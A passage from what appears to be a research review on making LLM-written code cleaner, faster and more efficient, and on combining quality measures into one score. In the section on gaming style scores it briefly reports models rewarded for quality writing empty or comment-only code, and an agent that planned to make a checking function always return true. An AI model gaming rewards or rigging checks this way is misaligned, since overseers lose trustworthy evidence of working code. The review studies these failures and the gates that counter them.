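The analyser loop is a fairly good test of whether a push for style affects speed, because neither Pylint nor the two security tools check for slow code. Compared with a single attempt, the loop raised EvalPerf's instruction-count score by about two points for both Gemma models and lowered it by 2.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.24 for gpt-oss-120b. Only the gpt-oss-120b change exceeds the margin of error, so the loop had no consistent effect on speed.

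The quality instruction is harder to interpret because it also included efficiency as a goal. It didn't clearly raise any model's instruction-count score, and Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 78.11 to 68.91.

On Mercury and EffiBench-X, which measure clock time, the six prompting, feedback and retrieval techniques scored higher than best-of-four in 22 and 21 of 24 comparisons, respectively. On EvalPerf, they scored higher in only 5 of 24. Because clock times are noisier, Kadam treats EvalPerf as the main measure and doesn't count the faster times as a real gain.

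### Training on one preference

Kadam's three training methods all used tests and analyser findings. Supervised fine-tuning used programs that passed the tests and had no findings. Preference training used pairs of passing programs and favoured the program with fewer findings in each pair. Reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed the tests and had no findings.

Reinforcement learning reduced issues the most, roughly halving them on both Gemma models compared with a single attempt. It was also the only training method still ahead of best-of-n at 16 calls. But the judge rated the trained models' code about the same as best-of-four's. All three methods lowered Gemma 4 31B's HumanEval+ score by 8 to 11 points, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B's changed by less than the margin of error.

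Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, trained separate models for six preferences, including conciseness. They gathered 120,833 solutions, written by people and by three larger models, that passed all the tests for 4,500 problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Most training pairs contrast two extremes for the same problem. For conciseness, the preferred program has the fewest tokens and the rejected program has the most. They measured complexity by cyclomatic complexity and efficiency by instruction count.

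One paper compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training. DPO makes the preferred program more likely relative to the rejected one, but it can make both less likely. In an example from the paper, a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.3, the rejected answer 0.2 and a third answer 0.5. DPO could change these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. This fully satisfies DPO's objective, yet the model writes the preferred answer less often. If the third answer is wrong, correctness falls. Supervised fine-tuning would push the preferred answer's probability towards 1.

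Yin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning followed by DPO, and their own method, which starts out close to fine-tuning and shifts towards DPO as the model gives the training answers higher probability. They tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters on 500 other problems, with five programs per problem.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the largest of the Qwen models. Each row comes from a separately trained set of models. The correctness row gives the share of problems with at least one passing program, and the security row comes from a separate benchmark. The last four rows give the share of passing programs that, depending on the row, have no code smells or beat the APPS reference solution on the quality listed.

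| Trained for | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| Security | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| No code smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Efficiency | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| Low complexity | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Conciseness | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

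For this model, complexity and conciseness changed greatly, while efficiency improved less, partly because it started higher. Complexity and conciseness also changed greatly for the other five models, and after fine-tuning followed by DPO, at least 93% of their passing programs were shorter than the reference. DPO alone was usually the weakest method. The differences between the other three methods are mostly small, and with so few passing programs they are weak evidence of which method is best.

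Yin and colleagues report overall correctness only for the models trained on correctness. For some of the others, one can work out a minimum from the share of problems with at least one program that both passes and meets the preference, because the overall pass rate can't be lower than that share. After fine-tuning for low complexity, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote a program that was both correct and simpler than the reference for 22.8% of problems. The original model wrote a correct program, simple or not, for only 20.8%, so training for simplicity didn't reduce its correctness. Nor did it reduce the correctness of the other five models.

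Simplicity itself probably isn't the reason. Every preferred program in the training data was a correct solution to a similar problem, so the models were also being trained to solve such problems.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning for conciseness reduces correctness. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B produced a correct and shorter program for 17.0% of problems. This figure excludes correct programs that were not shorter, so the overall pass rate could have fallen from 20.8% to as low as 17.0%, or it could have risen. The same calculation rules out a drop in pass rate for only two of the six models.

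Yin and colleagues didn't measure how a model trained on one preference did on the others. A model trained for conciseness might also write faster code, since short programs often call built-in functions, or it might use dense expressions that are harder to read. The choice of training pairs makes less readable code a real risk. Each problem had about 27 correct solutions, and the one with the fewest tokens is likely to contain the kind of shortcuts that make `slice_search` short. Many of those programs wouldn't be more concise by the Boehm definition, because they are no less redundant than a longer, clearer solution.

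### Gaming a style score

A technique that optimises a single style score can raise it without improving the code. The Maintainability Index, which gave a perfect score to effectively empty output, makes this especially easy. A common version of the formula is:

index = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171

V is the program's volume, a measure of size based on its operators and operands. G is its cyclomatic complexity, and L is its number of lines. A program with a volume of 100, a complexity of 3 and 7 lines scores about 67. Every term after 171 is a deduction for size or branching, and nothing in the formula depends on what the program does, so the best way to raise the score is to delete code.

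Reinforcement learning has no built-in safeguard against a model raising its reward by writing no code. If the reward is minus the number of linter findings, a working program with three findings gets −3 and an empty file gets 0, so training makes empty files more likely. Kadam cites an experiment in which a model rewarded for quality alone learned to write empty code or nothing but comments.

The usual remedy is a correctness gate, which gives no reward to a program that fails its tests. Blyth and colleagues built one into their fitness formula. Kadam also required programs to pass tests during reinforcement learning, and the model didn't collapse into writing trivial ones. But a gate depends on the reliability of its tests. In another case Kadam cites, an agent in training planned to make the checking function always return true.

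A gate also can't detect a change that passes the tests and the analyser without improving the code. In a user study of CORE, a tool that has models fix an analyser's findings, human reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed the analyser. Kadam therefore recommends scoring the result with a measure the technique didn't optimise, such as human ratings or a judge from another company. By that standard, the analyser loop's 61–64% reduction in issues is evidence that models can satisfy an analyser. Its effect on readability should be taken from the judge's results, which showed a much smaller gain on three of the four models.

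## What happens when a model is pushed towards speed or low memory

Speed and memory scores are harder to game than a linter's warning count because an evaluator measures them by running the program. But optimising for speed puts correctness at greater risk than fixing style does, because making a program faster usually means changing how it works, while most style fixes leave the algorithm alone.

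### How optimisation breaks working code

A fast algorithm often depends on conditions that a slow one doesn't need. For the pair-sum task, sorting the list and searching from both ends takes far fewer steps than trying every pair:

```python
def two_ends(a, k):
    b = sorted(a)
    i, j = 0, len(b) - 1
    while i < j:
        total = b[i] + b[j]
        if total == k:
            return True
        if total < k:
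            i += 1
        else:
            j -= 1
    return False
```

This works only if the list is in order, the correct end moves after each comparison, and the search stops before the two ends meet. With `i <= j` instead of `i < j`, the function can use the same position twice, which is the bug in `whole_set`. A test suite with only odd targets would again miss it.

*SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of a similar fault. The system profiles a program and has a language model rewrite the slowest parts. In the example, a Java loop works along a row of numbers and recalculates each from its neighbours. The model rewrote the loop to handle two numbers at a time, but the new version calculates both before storing either, so the second calculation uses an outdated value of the first.

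A simplified example is replacing each inner number in the row 0, 8, 4, 0 with the average of its neighbours. The original order of steps gives 2 and then 1, because the second average uses the new 2. The rewritten order gives 2 and then 4, because the second average uses the old 8.

Peng and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and reported no discrepancies in this benchmark. The benchmark's accuracy check only requires the output to meet a threshold, and the method repeats the calculation many times, so the two versions' outputs may end up close enough for both to pass.

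They did find two other faults that the tests missed. Of 145 optimised C++ programs that passed their tests, one had lost its core function. The optimised version of PMD, a tool that analyses Java code, passed its unit tests but gave different output for 2 of 601 files.

### Asking for faster code

*ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) uses the term "spurious optimization" for an edit that makes a program faster but wrong. The researchers gave six models working Python solutions to contest problems and asked for faster versions. Since every starting program was correct, a model that returned them all unchanged would have had a pass rate of 100% and a speedup (old running time divided by new) of 1.

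With a plain instruction, the six models' pass rates ranged from 29.8% to 66.6%, so even the best, GPT-4o, broke a third of the programs. Adding two examples of a slow program and its faster version changed five models' pass rates by less than seven percentage points, but CodeLlama 13B's fell from 57.5% to 22.5%.

Waghjale and colleagues also asked the model for a second revision, using one of three kinds of feedback: the model's critique of its own code, the results of running the code on the public tests, or the model's comments on those results. The table shows each pass rate, followed by the speedup.

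| Method | GPT-4o | CodeLlama 13B | DeepSeekCoder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 66.6%, 1.64 | 57.5%, 1.44 | 29.8%, 2.11 |
| Model's own criticism | 47.8%, 2.72 | 15.8%, 2.02 | 13.6%, 2.73 |
| Test results | 60.8%, 2.19 | 54.6%, 1.51 | 27.4%, 2.34 |
| Model's comments on test results | 58.8%, 2.39 | 16.2%, 1.37 | 19.6%, 3.54 |

For all six models, feedback from raw test results led to fewer broken programs than the other two kinds of feedback, but all three led to more than the instruction alone. Feedback in words usually gave larger speedups. According to Waghjale and colleagues, it made a few programs much faster and broke others, while test results sped up more programs by smaller amounts. When they had DeepSeekCoder repeat the revisions up to four times, the pass rate kept falling.

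Fine-tuning preserved correctness better but lost most of the speedup. In the best version, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeekCoder were trained on sequences of programs that the same person had submitted for a problem. About 70% of their edited programs were correct, and the speedup was 1.01, or 1%. Leaving the programs unchanged would have been better, because the models broke about 30% of them.

In a second test, the models wrote programs from scratch for 48 problems. GPT-4o solved 25 on its first attempt, 18 after criticising its own code and 25 after seeing test results. This agrees with the editing results, though 48 problems are too few to detect small differences.

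These models are now old, but a larger, later model did much better in a similar test. Peng and colleagues had models optimise HumanEval's reference solutions in C++. GPT-4o kept 65% of them correct when simply asked to optimise them, about the same as in ECCO. With the full SysLLMatic system, GPT-4o kept 88% correct and Qwen3-Coder 480B kept 94%.

However, the two studies got opposite results when they added a round of criticism. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 65% to 87% in SysLLMatic but fell from 66.6% to 47.8% in ECCO. This could be because SysLLMatic's HumanEval tasks are easier than ECCO's contest problems, or because SysLLMatic's feedback draws on measured running times.

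### Showing the model where the time goes

Total running time doesn't show which part of a program is slow. *EFFI-LEARNER* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the model a profile of the time and memory each line uses. The model revises the program, and the system profiles the new version. This process repeats up to five times in the main experiment.

In one example, the task was to find the number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. The first program counted how often each number occurred. Profiling showed that the counting line took 30.9 of the program's 31.2 milliseconds. The model replaced the counting loop with XOR, which cancels out pairs of equal numbers, and the time fell to 0.11 milliseconds.

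The faster version depends on the guarantee that every other number appears exactly twice. For the list [4, 4, 4, 7], counting would still find 7, but XOR gives 3.

Huang and colleagues varied what the model received to test whether the profile helped. The table shows how average running time and peak memory changed from the first version.

| Information given | CodeLlama-70B: time | CodeLlama-70B: peak | GPT-3.5 Turbo: time | GPT-3.5 Turbo: peak |
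|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | +51.9% | +154.9% | −11.1% | −14.1% |
| Total time and memory | +51.9% | +157.8% | −16.7% | −35.7% |
| Memory per line | +1.9% | −75.9% | −5.6% | −59.6% |
| Time per line | −1.9% | −75.9% | −8.3% | −60.1% |
| Both per line | −9.6% | −75.9% | −22.2% | −60.5% |

CodeLlama-70B's code became 51.9% slower when the model was given the total figures and just as slow when it was given none, so the totals neither caused the slowdown nor helped. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the total figures reduced running time more than either line profile did alone. Using both line profiles together worked best for both models.

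A few programs probably account for much of CodeLlama-70B's results. The averages include only tasks where both the first and the revised program passed, which for this model was about 74 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems. Across those tasks, the average slowdown of 0.27 seconds adds up to only about 20 seconds, and the fall in peak memory to about 6 GB. A few programs that were very slow or used a lot of memory could cause changes of that size, which would also explain why the peak fell by exactly 75.9% with each of three kinds of profile.

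The paper's most striking result is based on even fewer programs. The average running time of StarCoder2-15B's code fell by 87.1%, but the model's pass rate after optimisation was 0.4%, or about four programs.

The main experiment showed little sign of a trade-off between time and memory. Average running time fell for all 22 models, and peak memory rose for only four, by at most 5%. However, *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rani and colleagues in which models' suggestions for optimising Matlab code often increased memory and energy use.

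EffiLearner broke far fewer programs than the methods in ECCO. Pass rates fell by 0 to 0.5 percentage points for the 16 models with published figures. Most of these models initially solved few problems, so the loss is larger as a share of their working programs, about 2.7% overall.

The main reason is probably that EffiLearner replaces the current program with a revision only if the revision passes the open tests, as Emami and colleagues explain in their rerun of it on newer models. The remaining losses come from cases that those tests don't cover. ECCO's loop apparently had no such rule, so bad edits could lower its pass rates.

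### Training on measured time and memory

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to optimise code. The model receives a problem, a program, the program's measured performance and a goal, such as less running time, lower peak memory or a smaller memory integral. It then writes a revised program. A separate system runs the revision and keeps whichever program does better.

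Venus is a benchmark built from LeetCode problems, with an average of 106.6 human solutions per Python problem. A program's time score is the percentage of human solutions that take at least as long to run, and the two memory scores work the same way. Unlike Mercury's Beyond score, this is a true percentile, so the 200 ms program that scored 90% in the earlier Beyond example would score 20% here.

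Du and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on pairs of slow and fast programs, preference training, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reinforcement learning used this reward:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × efficiency

The format reward is 1 if the answer has the required layout and −1 otherwise. The correctness reward is 1 for repairing a broken program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, −0.5 for leaving a broken one broken and −1 for breaking a working one. The efficiency reward is tanh(gain), where the gain is the fraction by which the revision reduces time, memory or the integral, depending on the goal. The tanh function limits the effect of extreme values. A program that fails its tests gets no efficiency reward.

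Suppose a working program takes 2 seconds. Returning it unchanged in the right format earns a reward of 0.2 + 0.25, or 0.45. A correct revision that takes 1 second has a gain of 0.5 and earns about 0.59. A revision that breaks the program earns 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.30. Attempting the one-second version therefore raises the average reward only if the chance of breaking the program is less than about 16%. Even for a revision that would take almost no time, the limit is only about 23%, so this reward discourages reckless optimisation.

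The table shows results on Venus's 300 test problems. The two trained models had ten rounds of revision. Qwen 2.5 3B without the training and OpenAI's o4-mini each had one attempt. Failed programs count as zero in the last three columns.

| Model | Pass rate | Time | Peak memory | Memory integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27.99% | 12.40% | 13.24% | 10.29% |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 48.67% | 26.78% | 25.30% | 22.50% |
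| With reinforcement learning | 61.67% | 45.17% | 48.05% | 38.95% |
| o4-mini | 89.11% | 56.85% | 53.41% | 45.71% |

Reinforcement learning improved all three efficiency scores, and the higher pass rate explains only part of the improvement. The average score among correct programs (each score divided by the pass rate) also rose, from 44% to 73% for time, from 47% to 78% for peak memory and from 37% to 63% for the integral.

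But the comparison is unequal, because it sets ten rounds against one attempt. The reinforcement-learning model's pass rate rose from 47% to 62% over the rounds, so the extra attempts account for a good part of the gain in correctness. The fine-tuned model did much worse over the same ten rounds, though. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning and preference training both stopped improving after the first few rounds.

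Some of the trained model's programs were very inefficient. After eight rounds, 8% of its answers were faster than every human solution, but 7.33% were slower than all of them, compared with 0.33% for the original model. For peak memory, 7% used less than every human solution and 10.33% used more. The trained model solved more than twice as many problems, so some of these inefficient programs may be crude solutions to problems that the original model couldn't solve. That can't be the full explanation, because o4-mini solved even more problems and none of its programs were slower than every human solution.

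Du and colleagues' main results use an instruction to save both time and memory. They don't report how aiming for only one affects the other. They also didn't measure readability or code length.

### Testing the gains more widely

In a larger comparison, Kadam tested 66 published techniques for style, efficiency and security on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved the quality they targeted at least slightly compared with a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, while 22 did worse. If all 66 were exactly as good as best-of-n, one or two would still appear better by chance.

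In about half the cases, the efficiency techniques reduced running time without reducing instruction counts. These speedups may still be real. SysLLMatic made the Java application BioJava run 3.62 times as fast by splitting its work across processor cores, so users get results sooner even though the program used about 2.2 times as many processor cycles. Parallel processing is less likely to help a short function, so if one runs faster without executing fewer instructions, noise in the timings is a more plausible explanation.

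Sun and colleagues had three models write patches for real repository issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, using prompts and feedback aimed at maintainability, security and performance efficiency. They studied how pursuing one of these qualities affected the others, and concluded that optimising them through prompts was unstable.

If asking a model for faster code doesn't reliably produce faster code, the effect is unstable rather than a trade-off, because there is no dependable gain to weigh against a loss elsewhere. Kadam also points out that the experiment covered only one type of task and didn't match computing budgets.

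### Effects on length and complexity

SysLLMatic is one of the few projects to measure what optimisation does to the structure of code. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to optimise five Java applications of 8,000 to 400,000 lines. They prompted the model to improve performance and set no goals for code quality. The table shows the average changes in the files they optimised.

| Application | Lines per file | Cyclomatic complexity per function | Functions per file |
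|---|---|---|---|
| BioJava | +10.5% | +2.1% | +8.9% |
| Fop | −7.7% | +1.7% | +1.8% |
| PMD | −3.6% | −1.0% | +1.5% |
| GraphChi | +15.3% | +21.1% | +10.8% |
| ZXing | +15.0% | +3.4% | +3.9% |

Files became longer in three applications, and functions became more complex in four. Most of the complexity increases were small. GraphChi's average rose by 21.1%, but only from 1.43 to 1.73, so its functions were still very simple.

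The extra code didn't always make the applications much faster. The five applications ran 1.54 times as fast on average, but without BioJava the average was only about 1.02. GraphChi's running time improved by less than 10%, even though its code had the largest increases in length and complexity.

Small C++ functions also grew. The HumanEval programs averaged 17.5 lines before optimisation, which added 4.5 lines and deleted 2.3, a net increase of about 13%. The Java loop that recalculates a row of numbers went from 3 lines to 10, mostly because it now handles two numbers at a time and then any number left over.

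Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting code into more functions may make it easier to read, but they didn't ask anyone to rate it. *ECCO* and *EFFI-LEARNER*, like *Afterburner*, report correctness, time and memory but not readability or length. There is some evidence that optimisation makes code longer and slightly more complex, but these experiments didn't directly test whether people find it harder to read or maintain. They also don't show whether training a model for speed changes its style in ordinary programming.

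### When optimisation costs more than it saves

Optimising code with a language model takes energy, and the faster program has to run many times to save that energy again. Emami and colleagues describe a measure that Coignion and colleagues introduced in 2025:

break-even runs = energy used to optimise / energy saved per run

If a model uses 10,000 joules to optimise a program and cuts the program's energy use from 3 joules per run to 2, the program breaks even after 10,000 runs. In the experiments by Coignion and colleagues, the number of runs needed varied widely. One very inefficient program went from 318 joules per run to 2.6 and broke even within 100 runs. Another optimisation saved 49% per run but needed 220,324 runs to break even, because the saving in joules was small compared with the energy the model had used.

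That measure compares optimised code with the model's own first version. Emami and colleagues instead compared optimised code with EffiBench's human solutions. They repaired faulty tests for 122 of the benchmark's 1,000 problems, then ran EffiLearner on 11 open models in four configurations each.

In 42 of the 44 cases, the optimised code used 4% to 886% more energy than the human solutions, so no number of runs could recover the energy spent on optimisation. In the other two cases, recovering it would take about 3.4 million and 64 million runs. The human solutions were among the best available, so these results don't mean that EffiLearner made the models' code worse. They do suggest that someone who already has an expert's solution to a similar problem has little to gain from the process. Halving the maximum length of the models' answers cut the energy used for optimisation by 13–69%.

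Large applications can break even after far fewer runs because each run saves more energy. Peng and colleagues estimated that BioJava would break even after 226 runs and ZXing after 2,442, assuming each request to the model uses 0.3 watt-hours. They also considered 3 watt-hours per request, which would make both numbers ten times as high. At that higher figure, a company that runs BioJava 500 times a day would recover the energy within a week, while someone who runs it once a month would need almost two centuries.

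## Whether the measures can be reduced to one score

A single score would be convenient for ranking models on a leaderboard, choosing which model to use, and reinforcement learning, which needs one number to maximise. One argument for a single score is that models that do well on one measure also do well on the others, so any measure can stand in for the rest. Another is that the measures differ but can be combined using agreed weights.

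Whether a single measure can replace the others depends on whether the comparison is between different models, different programs, or the same model before and after a change.

### Comparing models

Kadam calculated correlations across thirteen current models, using one attempt per task. Models that solved a larger share of recent contest problems wrote cleaner code by default. The share solved had a correlation of −0.96 with maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and 0.90 with the judge's score for readability and maintainability. These models didn't clearly write faster code, since the share solved had a correlation of only 0.22 with EvalPerf's instruction-count score and 0.15 with Mercury's Beyond.

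Four of the thirteen models show the pattern.

| Model | Contest problems solved | Issues per 1,000 lines | Instruction-count score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.82% | 21.37 | 78.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.68% | 26.52 | 78.11 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 22.99% | 28.89 | 73.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.94% | 29.22 | 79.41 |

From top to bottom, the models solve fewer problems and their code has more issues. But gpt-oss-120b, which is last on both measures, has the best speed score.

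Thirteen models are enough to establish the link with maintainability issues but not to rule out a link with speed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.87 for the correlation with maintainability issues, and from about −0.4 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.22 with speed. The speed scores in the table are also within six points of each other, so a little noise could hide a real relationship.

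It's also not entirely clear what the −0.96 means, because the issue counts include programs that failed their tests. Kadam cites a preprint by Sonar, which sells SonarQube, the tool that counted the issues. The preprint found no clear link between how many tasks a model solved and how many issues its working programs had. It studied Java, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but part of Kadam's correlation may come from failed programs having more issues.

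On repository tasks, the speed of generated code seems to rise with capability. Scores on DeepSWE, which measures correctness, correlated at 0.95 with scores on GSO and 0.98 with scores on SWE-fficiency, which both measure speed. One likely reason is that an agent can't do well on either speed benchmark with patches that don't work, so both partly measure correctness.

Another reason is the choice of models. Three of the thirteen scored between 10% and 18% on DeepSWE, and the other ten between 54% and 77%. If a second benchmark separated these two groups just as sharply but ranked the models within each group at random, its correlation with DeepSWE would still be about 0.91, the same figure Kadam reports for FrontierCode. These correlations are good evidence that weak models are weak at everything, but much weaker evidence that the best model on one benchmark is also the best on another.

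Even a near-perfect correlation between two scores doesn't mean they are equally high. On SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents' code for function and security, the security score correlated at 0.97 with the DeepSWE score. Yet every frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. A buyer could use DeepSWE to guess which model writes the most secure code, but not to decide whether that code is secure enough.

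### Comparing programs

The link between correctness and quality looks much weaker across individual programs. *Benchmarking the Titans*, the C# study mentioned earlier, gave 85 tasks to four models and scored the 340 resulting programs. The correlation between correctness and a composite quality score was 0.075, and the paper concludes that the two are "empirically orthogonal", meaning unrelated.

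That conclusion is too strong for the data. Only 16 of the 340 programs failed, so correctness varied too little to show much about how it relates to the other measures. The tasks came from HumanEval, and the models were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3, all now old. Harder tasks would produce more failures and might lead to a different conclusion.

The composite also includes correctness as one of its five parts, which would normally create a small positive correlation even if the other four parts were unrelated to correctness. The result is still a useful warning about easy benchmarks, because once nearly every program passes, readers can't use the pass rate to identify the well-structured ones.

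Some measures overlap so much that one can nearly replace the other. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-generated functions and found that complexity metrics added little to a plain size count. A 100-line function usually has more branches than a 10-line one, so a raw difference in complexity may only mean that one function is longer.

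In the C# programs, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth (how many loops and conditions sit inside one another) had a correlation of 0.706, so there is a case for dropping a few structural metrics. This isn't a reason to drop speed or correctness, because counts of lines or branches don't measure either.

### Changing one model

Correlations across models can't predict what happens when somebody changes a model's prompt or training. Suppose three models each write code once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt to make the code fast, and an evaluator scores the code's speed and clarity out of 100.

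| Model | Plain prompt: speed, clarity | Speed prompt: speed, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40, 50 | 50, 40 |
| Middle | 60, 70 | 70, 60 |
| Strong | 80, 90 | 90, 80 |

Under either prompt, models that write faster code also write clearer code, with a correlation of 1 across the three models. Pooling all six results still gives a correlation of about 0.83. Switching from the weak model to the strong one therefore improves both speed and clarity. But for every model, the speed prompt raises speed by ten points and lowers clarity by ten.

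Kadam's data show this reversal. Models whose code had fewer maintainability issues also tended to write more correct code. But when the analyser loop was applied to a single model, it removed most of the issues and usually lowered correctness on HumanEval+. Kadam also cites AutoSafeCoder, a security technique that reduced the number of issues an analyser found but lowered HumanEval pass@1 from 0.9085 to 0.8780.

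Even two measures of the same quality can move in opposite directions, as the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity did in MaintainCoder, another study that Kadam cites. Multi-agent systems scored well on the index, but their code became less correct after the requirements changed, which is when maintainable code should have helped.

A pass rate is a reasonable first guide to which model writes tidier code, but a poor guide to which writes faster code. It can't show whether a new prompt, feedback loop or training method has improved anything besides correctness.

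### Adding the measures up

If no single measure will do, an evaluator can put each one on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, and take a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × measure₁ + weight₂ × measure₂ + ...

The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each measure counts. Suppose program A scores 0.2 on time and 1.0 on memory, while program B scores 1.0 on time and 0.5 on memory.

| Weights (time, memory) | A | B | Winner |
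|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.85 | B |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.65 | A |

The programs are the same in both rows. Their scores are equal when the weight on time is 5/13, or about 0.385, and B wins with any higher weight. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding what matters, and the right weights for a phone with little memory may differ from those for a busy server.

A measure's effect on the combined score depends on its scale as well as its weight. If all programs score about the same on a measure, it has little effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, correctness has a weight of one fifth, but the four models' average correctness scores all lie between 96.37% and 98.53%, so correctness can put one model ahead of another by at most about 0.4 points out of 100.

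That study gives its five parts equal weight, but two of them, complexity and nesting, largely measure the same thing, so tangled structure counts almost twice. The paper acknowledges that equal weighting is a design choice that may not generalise, and leaves calibration by experts to future work. It also describes the fifth part as performance in one place and as "professionalism" (documentation comments and checks for missing values) in another, so it is unclear whether speed counts at all.

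All four models have composite scores between 37.69 and 40.80. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are only 0.62 points apart, but Claude's programs had less than half the cyclomatic complexity of GPT-4's and a median running time 2.7 times as long. A team that cares about either property would learn more from the separate figures. Huang and colleagues chose not to combine their metrics, to avoid "subjective weighting" of measures with different meanings and scales. They report each model's results as a profile and say that these profiles aren't meant as an overall ranking.

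### Whose priorities?

The people who use the code could choose the weights. In Sun and colleagues' two workshops, practitioners put maintainability and readability first, and warned that generated code could make technical debt, the future work a project takes on by accepting poor code now, build up faster.

If an evaluator instead weighted each quality by how often researchers study it, speed and memory would outweigh maintainability, and the practitioners would probably object. But two workshops are too few to set the weights for the whole industry. A team that writes trading software or runs code on small devices might well put speed or memory first.

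A ranking of priorities also isn't precise enough to produce a score. Suppose everyone agrees that memory matters more than time. With weights of 0.45 for time and 0.55 for memory, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.725, even though B uses more memory. A scores higher only if memory's weight is above about 0.615. To choose between these two programs, people would have to agree on how much more important memory is than time, and the workshop rankings don't provide that information for any pair of qualities.

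### Correctness gates

Weighted sums let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for time and memory but not for correctness. Suppose the five measures each have a weight of 0.2. The one-line `return True` program from earlier gets 0 for correctness and 1 for everything else, for a total of 0.8. A working program that gets 1 for correctness and 0.7 for everything else has a lower total, 0.76.

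A correctness gate fixes this by applying the weighted sum only to working programs. Nobody then has to decide how many lines of tidier code would make up for a wrong answer, which is one of the hardest questions about weights.

Gates vary in strictness. Improta and colleagues also built CQBench, a set of 27,346 tasks in Python, Java and C that are especially likely to produce code with quality problems. Its gate is deliberately permissive, rejecting only empty or nearly empty programs. This blocks the easiest way to game a style score, but a full-length program that gives a wrong answer can still pass.

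### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is the most developed attempt to combine correctness and quality in one score. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models. Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The repositories' maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

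Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style or readability. The maintainer gives each criterion a weight. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Suppose a task has two blockers, correct behaviour (weight 50) and a limit on the size of the change (10), and two non-blockers, readability (20) and type safety (20). A patch that fails only on readability scores 80%, but one that fails only on the size limit scores zero, even though the size limit has half the weight of readability.

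The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check behaviour, and commands run the project's build, linter and style checks.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Scope checks limit which files may change, how many lines may change and how much the code may grow.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability and design against written instructions.

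A language model adapts the reference tests to fit the patch where correct solutions could use different function names or error messages. This addresses the fault that OpenAI found most often in SWE-bench Verified. The scope checks also avoid a problem with counting changed lines, because the maintainer sets the limit for each task and can loosen it for tasks that require a clean-up.

Blockers can be demanding. In one task, the agent has to add a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it throughout the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination.

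The objection is sensible, but whether it justifies a zero is a matter of judgement. METR's study showed that maintainers don't always agree about what to merge. Another maintainer might have made the same criterion a non-blocker, and the patch would then have kept most of its score.

Lu and colleagues publish a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker, alongside the score. The two usually differ little. In June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks, so its passing patches received about 93% of the available credit on average. Perfect style in every passing patch would have raised the score by 3.8 points, while failures on blockers lowered it by 42.4 points.

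Kadam calls this difference a quality penalty and found that it ranged from 1.25 to 7.59 points for the models tested. The penalty leaves out some of the worst quality faults, because blockers include limits on scope and design, as in the `LOG_WARNING()` task, and failing a blocker lowers the pass rate instead. A small penalty therefore doesn't show that quality is nearly solved. To separate quality faults from incorrect behaviour in the pass rate, Cognition would have to report how often patches fail only on blockers unrelated to behaviour.

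The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, for example by expecting an agent that fixes a bug to find the same bug in similar code nearby. The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning setting.

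| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
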